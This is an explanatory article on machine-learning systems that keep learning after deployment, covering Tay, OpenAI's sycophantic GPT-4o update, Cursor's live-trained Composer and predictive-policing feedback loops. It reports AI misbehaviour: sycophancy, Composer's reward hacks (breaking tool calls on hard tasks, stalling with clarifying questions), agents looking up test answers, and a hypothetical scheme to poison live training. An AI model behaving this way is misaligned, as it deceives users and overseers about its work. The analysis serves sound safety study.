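# Risks of machine-learning systems that keep learning and acting without human oversight

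## What it means for a system to keep learning without oversight

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a person. Most machine-learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them, but some keep adjusting to what people type, click, buy or complain about. What these systems learn can change decisions about money, policing or medical treatment before anyone has reviewed it. A related danger arises when automated systems belonging to different organisations interact in a market, on the roads or on the internet. Even if each behaves as its owner intended, together they can do damage that none would have done alone.

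### Training, release and learning in use

A model is the part of a machine-learning system that turns an input into an output, such as an email into a verdict of "spam". In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the output depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A large language model, which produces text, has billions of them. Training sets these numbers. A training program feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers don't choose individual weights, and looking at one reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. Deployment means putting the model to use, with real users or real decisions.

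Developers of large language models usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, in that order. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Programmers use the same version of CodeBot for months while its developer gathers feedback, then trains and tests a second version to replace it. CodeBot is a *locked system*, meaning that its behaviour stays fixed until its developer releases a new version (medical-device regulators also use the term "locked").

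Now suppose that CodeBot's weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions. After six months the programmers are working with a model that no tester has examined. This is *continual learning*, in which a system's behaviour keeps changing with new experience after it is deployed. The ISO/IEC (2022) standard on AI vocabulary defines it as "incremental training" that continues while the system operates. The term excludes ordinary releases of new versions, because somebody decides on each one. The distinction is less clear if a company releases a retrained version every few hours and nobody studies it first.

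There are several reasons to want such a system. A CodeBot trained in January has no information about software libraries released in March. It cannot adopt a team's own conventions, and it will repeat a mistake on the same code after a hundred corrections. The problem is worse for *agents*, AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as running programs, trading or sending messages, because new tasks and tools keep appearing after the developer has frozen the weights, as *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out. The slides of *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) list personalisation, a changing world and the chance to avoid the cost of retraining from scratch. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the ability to learn bit by bit as a large part of what makes human workers valuable.

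The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on new material tends to overwrite its earlier abilities. Transformer reports some evidence that the problem may be worse in larger language models. Developers can avoid it by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model a place to store notes.

### What changes when a system learns

Writers disagree about whether note-keeping counts. The Oxford Martin article reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and excludes an assistant that merely looks up earlier chats. The wider usage suits a discussion of harm better, since a person who receives a worse decision is no better off because it came from a text file. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, takes the wider view and gives it a compact form:

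(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the system has stored outside the weights, e is the latest experience, and U is the rule that turns experience into an update. *Weight-based learning* changes θ, while *memory-based learning* changes only s, by storing notes or past experience that the system reads later.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), divide continual learning into three levels according to where the change takes place.

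- **Level 1, in-context.** The system accumulates information over the turns of one session, inside the stretch of text that the model takes in at once. Closing the session erases it. Any chatbot that remembers the start of a conversation does this.
- **Level 2, storage-based.** The system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. Examples are the memory feature in ChatGPT and the files of "skills" that some agents keep.
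- **Level 3, parameter-based.** Experience changes the system's own parameters, which usually means the weights but can also mean the way in which a system connects several models.

One product can combine all three mechanisms. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the first two as already in wide use and weight changes after release as mostly confined to research. Even the mildest carries risk, as they note that long sessions already weaken the safeguards of some current models. They call a system with none of these mechanisms "frozen", which can mislead because a chatbot with a memory still changes even though its weights are frozen. The word is clearer when it refers only to the weights.

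In their notation, the system's output is a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the user's query and z is the system's internal state, including its weights, memories and past inputs. In a locked system z never changes, so the same query has the same distribution of possible answers no matter who asks it or when. A learning system loses this consistency because z changes with experience. Two copies of one release that serve different users begin to behave differently, and neither matches the copy in the testing laboratory for long.

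### Learning, consequence and review

People discussing "AI that learns on its own" tend to treat three properties as one: the system keeps learning, its decisions matter, and nobody reviews what it has learned or decided. Any of these can occur without the other two.

A phone keyboard that picks up its owner's slang keeps learning, but its worst error is a silly suggestion, which the owner sees before sending the message. A locked program that marks possible tumours on scans informs very important decisions, but it doesn't learn from the scans it processes, and a radiologist reads every scan. Nobody reviews a camera's face detector, but it is also a locked model, and its errors produce only blurry photographs.

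The systems that deserve the most concern keep learning, act on what they learn, and have no human oversight. A locked system, which no longer learns, can still do serious harm by making bad decisions about people for years with no one checking. But it will fail in the same way each time, at least while its surroundings stay the same, so a careful tester has a chance of finding the fault before the system is put to use.

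Official definitions also separate learning from independence. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional. In *Exploring the Complexity of AI Applications in the Public Sector*, Huang, Gil-Garcia and Gascó-Hernández (2024) rate US government systems by how much human control they operate under, and treat self-learning as a separate property. One of these systems is Aidan, a US Department of Education chatbot that answers questions about federal student aid. Aidan combines limited human control with learning, because most of its answers go out without a human check and it keeps logs of conversations to improve later ones. The stakes are moderate, since a student may get wrong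 information about a loan or a grant. Huang and colleagues warn that without a checkpoint between the system and its users, errors in the data could spread into answers on a large scale, and they suggest that people step in at regular intervals.

The term *unsupervised learning* often causes confusion here because it describes the training data, not the degree of human oversight. In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label, the answer the model should give. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the training process looks for patterns in them, such as groups of similar customers. The data is still finite and unchanging, as IBM's *What is continual learning?* notes. A bank's analysts might use unsupervised learning to sort customers into groups, check every group by hand and never update the model again. A spam filter that retrains each night on messages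 users mark as junk uses supervised learning, because those marks are labels, but years may have passed since anyone checked what it has learned.

### What makes oversight easy or hard

*Human oversight* here means that people can see what a system has learned or decided, understand it, and stop or reverse it in time. An engineer who gets an alert but cannot undo the change does not provide oversight, and neither does a manager who can shut the system off but does not know what has changed.

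The choice between weights and memory matters most when someone needs to undo what a system has learned. If a stored document leads an assistant to give harmful answers, someone can delete the document. If training has worked the same pattern into the weights, someone has to alter the parameters without damaging everything else that depends on them. The Oxford Martin article compares this to brain surgery and says that nobody can yet make such changes reliably. A developer who has kept an older copy of the weights can go back to it, but loses the useful learning along with the bad.

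Stored lessons can be easy to inspect. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), a language model reviews an agent's successful attempt at a task and writes down at most three lessons. Each has a title, a description of when to apply it and one to three sentences of advice, which a person can read in seconds. Researchers can also test stored lessons one at a time. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) compares an agent that has its complete store with the same agent minus one entry, repeating each comparison five times, to find entries that do harm on later tasks.

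Still, people cannot always read an agent's memory, and they may eventually be able to interpret changes to its weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn in use, allows for both possibilities. Readable notes also help only if someone reads them. An agent that writes fifty notes a day for each of a thousand customers produces 50,000 a day, more than any person could read.

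How far updates can change a system matters as much as whether people can read them. The essay calls updates unbounded if they can carry the system arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. A heating controller that can change the temperature by at most two degrees is bounded, whatever it learns. An assistant that trains every night from the previous night's result, with no limit on the total change, is unbounded even if each step is tiny. Most systems lie somewhere in between. According to the essay, all the risks it describes are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and unreadable. The Oxford Martin article suggests a legal limit on the measured distance from the tested version, with a new evaluation if the system crosses it, though it concedes that no one has fully worked this out. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose "circuit-breakers" that pause or roll back learning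 when a system's behaviour becomes hard to predict. It also matters where a system stores what it learns, because a bad lesson in one user's memory file affects only that user, while the same lesson in shared weights affects everybody at once.

A learning system may have a person who approves each update before it takes effect, a person who only watches and can step in, or no one overseeing it. Approving each update gives the strongest control but is unworkable if updates arrive every minute. Watching can work for sudden failures, but it works badly for slow ones, because no single day's change looks alarming.

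A person can approve each of a system's decisions without checking what the system has learned. Huang and colleagues rate predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur, as low in autonomy because police officers usually examine and approve its results. But an officer who approves tonight's patrol plan has checked only that plan, and could approve every plan without examining whether the software has learned a false pattern from years of earlier patrols.

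### Feedback loops, drift, reward hacking and joint outcomes

In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs influence the data from which it, or another system, next learns or acts. For example, a music service plays a song often, counts the plays as evidence that people like it, and plays it more. A loop can also involve a second system, as when one company's chatbot writes web pages that another company later uses for training. The AI Act addresses a narrower case, in which a system's biased outputs become its own inputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for some of these systems and on 2 August 2028 for others, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page.

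*Drift* is a gradual change of behaviour away from that of the version which testers examined. It needs no attacker. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations with patients and, along the way, loses its ability to reason about their privacy. (Engineers also speak of "data drift", where the world changes and a locked system stays as it was. That is one of the problems that continual learning is supposed to solve.)

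*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Suppose a company trains its support assistant on the share of customers who do not write back. Solving customers' problems raises the score, but so does sending answers so tiresome that customers give up. The essay on agents that learn in use compares this to employees who can become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours. A developer can look for such flaws in the training tasks and remove them before release, but a system that learns on the job is scored by whatever the job happens to reward.

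A *joint outcome* is a result that several systems produce by interacting and that none of them would have produced alone. Suppose two navigation apps from rival companies both detect a jam on the main road and send their drivers down the same side street. The street could have handled either app's drivers, but together they jam it. This can happen without either app learning anything, and each company's engineers would find their own app working correctly. Similarly, the pricing programs of competing sellers can react to each other and arrive at a price above the level the sellers would reach if each acted independently. Economists call such a price *supracompetitive*, and it can arise without any agreement between the people who run the programs.

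## Assistants trained on their users' reactions: Tay, GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer

Users answer an assistant, rate it, correct it or give up on it, and its developer can turn those reactions into training data. The reactions are plentiful and easy to collect, but they measure quality imperfectly. People sometimes like answers that are bad for them, and a few will mislead a system for fun. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted in public without anyone checking its replies first. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flattering passed several rounds of tests. Cursor trained its coding model Composer on users' reactions and deployed new weights to them several times a day.

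### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the style of a 19-year-old American woman and used people's responses to refine its model of conversation, according to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because its similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had held tens of millions of conversations without a major incident.

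A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users did this by writing "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever came next, according to a later retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. Microsoft began deleting tweets and then suspended the account about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute, which was too many for anyone to read before they went out.

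Microsoft first blamed the users. A spokesperson told eWeek that some had coordinated to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that the company took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He said the attackers had exploited a vulnerability but did not say precisely what it was, as the BBC's Dave Lee noted in *Tay*. Five days later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The bot got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again.

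There is little evidence that Tay learned racism from Twitter, although it is often remembered that way. The Verge's report at the time, which Zeus News reproduces, found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of sentences users had told it to repeat. Repeating a sentence on request is not learning, because it doesn't change how the bot answers the next user. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* goes further and says that the abuse "had nothing to do with learning". It relies on an analysis by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who blamed poor software testing and traced the flaw to an open-source chatbot library.

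Some of the offensive tweets were unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The retrospective in the database takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed its users' language. That is possible, but the tweet dates from launch day, so Tay would have had to learn this within hours. The phrase could also have come from text that Microsoft used before the launch, or from a clumsy splicing of stock replies. Outsiders could not test this by asking the same question of a copy of Tay that had never interacted with the public, because they had no such copy. The retrospective also describes the repeat function as built in, while other accounts leave open whether Tay had learned it.

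Tay is therefore weak evidence about continual learning, but better evidence about oversight. Microsoft let strangers post through a public account too quickly for anyone to check what they wrote, and that would have gone wrong even if the bot had learned nothing.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

GPT-4o did learn from users' reactions, and OpenAI reviewed the result before release. It was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It was a locked system, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model markedly *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

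OpenAI used the ratings in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model responds to prompts, each response gets a score called the reward, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

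An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer to a question about a business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and approval has 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. Changing only the weights, to 60% and 40%, makes the flattering answer win by 0.72 to 0.68.

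The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial in isolation, and OpenAI suspected that the combination had caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded, more bluntly, that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

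Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it required before a launch tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it. (Its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.) The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users rather than flattery by the model. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside OpenAI as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

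The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI's two measurements therefore appeared to confirm each other, though both missed the same fault.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team talks to each candidate and judges its tone, a step known in the company as a "vibe check". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and it opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy but some said that the model "felt" slightly off. In both accounts, the decision-makers released the model because its metrics were good, despite the unease of expert testers. OpenAI later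 said this was the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. This quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

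The previous version, known as GG, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI kept GG anyway because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Reverting to the previous version only helps if that version was sound, and a company that compares each update with the one before can miss a fault that has been growing over several updates.

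It is hard to say how much harm the flattery did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. The investigation connects the cases to a longer series of updates that made the chatbot more of a confidant, but the cases alone cannot show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

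OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps with answers that users like at first but find annoying by the next day. It may not help with flattery, since HH also did well on how often users came back each day. Social media feeds that train on engagement have the same difficulty. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and called sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

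OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating when it came out in August 2025, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### How Cursor shortened the cycle to hours

OpenAI's updates could be months apart. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, moved to an interval of hours between updates, starting with a small model called Tab. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions people accept and reject.

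Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold, and otherwise make none. Cursor's engineers choose the threshold, and the model learns in training which suggestions exceed it.

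This method needs fresh data because it estimates how to improve a model from that model's actions, and records collected before the last update come from a different model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can update the model again, and each round took between an hour and a half and two hours. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of opportunities for suggestions stayed the same, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions.

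Composer does much more than Tab. It is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Like its competitors, Cursor trains its agent mostly in simulation, with tasks and tools that match the real ones as closely as possible (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) announced that Cursor had begun training Composer on real users as well. Each training cycle runs as follows.

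1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their sessions.
2. Data pipelines convert these records into reward signals.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights in the direction that the rewards imply.
4. Automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark CursorBench, check the new version for significant losses of ability.
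5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues don't mention anyone studying what the model has learned before it is released. The automated tests check the model instead, and they can only find faults that someone has thought to test for.

Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training can only refine a model that is already good, because people stop using a bad one and then provide no feedback. A model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in simulation, where a failure wastes only computing time, but in live training it gets one attempt and a real customer has to deal with the result.

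Cursor reported that in an A/B test of versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the length of the test. The measures also closely resemble what the training rewards, as OpenAI's did. A model that attempted only easy edits would raise the share that users keep.

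It is also unclear how widely the five-hour cycle applied. In late April 2026 a customer complained on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), that the model had been brilliant three days earlier and was now useless, and blamed the constant retraining. Support replied that Composer 2 "is not retrained every 5 hours" and stays the same from day to day. Yet a few weeks after Composer 2 came out, Cassano said that Cursor was making live updates every few hours. Perhaps live training ran only on the version behind "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user and in which it tested Composer 1.5. Cursor has documented frequent live retraining of Composer 1.5, but that does not show that it retrained every later version the same way.

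### Composer's two reward hacks

Composer calls tools to do things like open a file or run a program, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid calls as useless for training. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty.

An example with invented numbers (Cursor doesn't publish its rewards) shows why breaking a call raised the model's expected score on hard tasks. If a success scores +1 and a failure −1, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A broken call is dropped from the data, which amounts to a score of 0. With a 70% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected score of +0.4, so it is better than breaking the call. With a 30% chance, the expected score is −0.4, so breaking the call is better.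 The two options are equal at 50%, and below that, training pushes the model towards breaking its own calls.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. If a broken call scores −1, even a task with a 1% chance of success is worth trying, because its expected score is −0.98, slightly better than −1. In Tab, Cursor had deliberately scored silence as 0 to give the model a way out of hopeless cases. With Composer, the engineers had created the same way out by accident, and it led the model away from the difficult tasks on which people most wanted help.

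The other hack was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalized for code it never wrote. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. In the invented numbers, an edit with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.2, while a question scores 0.

Cursor wanted Composer to ask a question when a request was unclear, such as when a programmer writes "fix the login page" and the page has three faults. But a quirk of the reward, which Jackson and colleagues do not explain, meant that the pressure towards asking never reversed. Without a correction, Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Each question could look sensible to the user, and the fault was visible only in the totals, which Cursor was monitoring. Its engineers changed the reward and the editing rate stabilised.

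### What real users catch and what they miss

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can learn to exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects reactions and converts them into rewards. But they argue that it is also easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

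Good evidence supports the part about simulations. Cassano says that models can sometimes tell an artificial environment from a real one, and then try tricks that raise their reward there. Cursor's Lee Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*, describes agents that searched a project's saved history for the finished solution, or looked online for copies of a public test with the answers exposed. Cursor then removed the history during the test and restricted which websites the agents could reach. Live training eliminates this kind of cheating, because a customer's new bug has no existing solution for the agent to find.

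Cursor's two examples fit the argument less well. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call had good reason to be annoyed, but the pipeline discarded the record, so the annoyance did not affect training. Monitoring revealed that the model was asking too many clarifying questions. A user's displeasure works as a bug report only if the software records it and either the reward reflects it or an engineer considers it. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition". This is correct, but the reward may not capture what users want. GPT-4o's update also had real users, and those in the trial preferred the flattering version.

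Training on users' reactions is most likely to miss faults that don't bother anyone at the time. Composer gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. A programmer will notice in that hour if the code crashes, but probably won't notice a security hole, a calculation that goes wrong only in leap years, or a shortcut that makes the program harder to change months later. Programmers also accept code that is nearly right when fixing it themselves would take longer than living with it, and they can't react to a better solution that the model never tried.

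People can even misjudge whether an assistant is helping them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects. The developers estimated that Cursor had made them 20% more productive, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. The experiment predates the live-trained Composer, and coding tools have improved much since then, so the result is weak evidence about current products. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason for caution about using people's impressions as a reward in training. Similarly, the customer on Cursor's forum suspected that daily retraining had caused the trouble. Support staff found real faults in the session, including empty responses and an overlong conversation, but retraining was not among them.

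Cursor could wait for better evidence, such as whether code passes review by colleagues or causes a failure two months later, but this evidence arrives slowly. At one release every five hours, a company goes through 144 versions in thirty days. By the time someone discovers a security hole, the version that wrote it has long since been replaced, although later versions may still write code the same way. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but will judge a finished piece of work. Cassano expects the training cycle to lengthen again as a result.

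Tay's history suggests that a coordinated group could also try to manipulate the model by repeatedly accepting suggestions that include a particular malicious software package, in the hope that it would learn to recommend the package to everybody. Billions of tokens from other users would dilute the group's effort and probably overwhelm it for common tasks. A small group would have more influence on rare tasks, where few other people leave feedback.

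### Whether the practice has spread

Training on users' reactions has become common, but mostly in the slower form OpenAI used, with separate releases. Robinson describes a loop in which Cursor's users rate responses and write comments, Cursor sorts the complaints by type of weakness, and its engineers build tests and training tasks for the next model. Cognition, a competitor, says that feedback from production directly drives its training runs. In one round, users complained that Cognition's model kept reporting bugs that didn't exist. Engineers found that the model had no efficient way to look up definitions in the code, added tools for this and retrained it. A five-hour cycle leaves out this step of having a person diagnose the problem before the weights change.

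Cassano called training models on their own products "the right move" for other companies that produce enough AI output and have a product to optimise against. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each version would need its own testing.

Even so, Cursor's later announcements emphasize other training methods. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and these led to new forms of reward hacking, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*. In July Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from records of developers working with agents. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (tbreak, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from the same month, describes a longer training run,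 model-generated examples and a wide range of practice tasks, but does not mention live training on users. Data from a code editor now helps to train a general model that also handles legal and financial work, but its effects reach users through ordinary releases, which leave time for review.

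## Predictive policing and recommendation feeds: decisions that produce their own training data

Composer's users see every edit the model makes, so a bad edit may draw a complaint. But many systems get no evidence about the options they pass over. A lender, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. If its software wrongly rates a group of people as safe, some of them default and the next round of training corrects the error. But people wrongly rated as risky get no loans, so they never make the repayments that would have corrected the error.

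This problem is worse in predictive policing, because patrols sent out on a mistaken prediction also produce records that seem to support it.

### Two districts and one patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem with one police officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district, so a district with 60% of the records gets 60% of the patrols. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour, but they add none for the district they didn't patrol.

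Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, perhaps because an earlier police chief preferred to send patrols to A. The table gives each district's chance of gaining a record from one day's patrol.

| Chance that a patrol finds a crime | New record for A | New record for B | A's share of new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both districts | 0.6 × 10% = 6% | 0.4 × 10% = 4% | 60% |
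| 10% in A, 11% in B | 0.6 × 10% = 6% | 0.4 × 11% = 4.4% | 57.7% |
| 10% in A, 11% in B, with the correction described below | 6% × 0.4 = 2.4% | 4.4% × 0.6 = 2.64% | 47.6% |

With equal crime rates, the patrols should be split evenly. But the new records have the same 6:4 ratio as the old ones, so a police chief who checked the forecasts against the new records would conclude that the software was accurate.

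Chance shifts the split while the urn holds few balls, and then the split settles. Ensign and colleagues show that A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts, here Beta(6, 4). Its mean is 60% and its standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, so two cities with identical crime could end up sending 45% and 75% of their patrols to A. A larger archive makes the original error more likely to persist. With starting counts of 600 and 400, A's final share is within about three points of 60% in 19 runs out of 20.

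Now suppose that a patrol in B finds a crime 11% of the time. B should get 52.4% of the patrols. Its share rises from 40% because it supplies 42.3% of the new records, but it keeps rising past 52.4%. Whatever the current split, B's share of new records is slightly larger than its share of patrols. In the long run B gets every patrol and A gets none, although their crime rates differ by one percentage point.

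A rough calculation from the model, ignoring chance, suggests that B would need about ten trillion recorded incidents to reach 90% of the patrols if the software keeps every record. If each record has a 1% chance of being discarded every day, the rate Ensign and colleagues use in their simulations, the same shift would take seven or eight years. Discarding old data helps a system keep up with a changing city, but it also speeds up the runaway concentration of patrols. When crime rates are close, the more pressing danger is that an old error persists.

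The larger the difference between two areas, the sooner the busier one gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures for the two areas of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded drug incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

### Correcting the records

The urn goes wrong because it counts incidents without adjusting for how many patrols each area gets. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the incidents that patrols find. If 60% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 60% of the incidents they find there, and 40% of those they find in B. New records then arrive in the ratio 10:11, the same as the crime rates (last row of the table), and the urn moves towards the right split from any starting point. Survey statisticians make a similar correction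 when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

A police force could apply this correction without access to the software's code, since it only filters the input data. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on a simulation of PredPol, a widely used commercial program, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle around that split.

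Incidents that residents report don't need this filter. A burglary victim in A phones the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, so reports keep arriving from a district even after the software stops sending patrols there. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, weighting reports and patrol findings equally gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The remaining error grows with the difference in crime rates. For the two Oakland areas, the same formula gives the busier one about 60% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

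All of this assumes that the rates at which residents report crime and patrols find it match the true crime rates. People who distrust the police may not call them, and officers may stop more people per hour in one district than in another. The correction removes the effect of where the patrols went but cannot remove either of these biases. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime in A, they will find less of it there, which would slow the loop.

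### Oakland and the decline of PredPol

PredPol's published algorithm borrows from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It estimates the crime rate in area r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the area's background rate, and the sum is over its past incidents, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω. The formula does not include race or income, and PredPol's founders described the system as race-neutral.

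Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime to see which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

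That result shows bias in the records passing into the forecasts, but it does not involve a feedback loop. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those extra incidents to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted places then widened. The 20% was not measured, so the simulation shows only what would happen if patrols do find more crime where they go.

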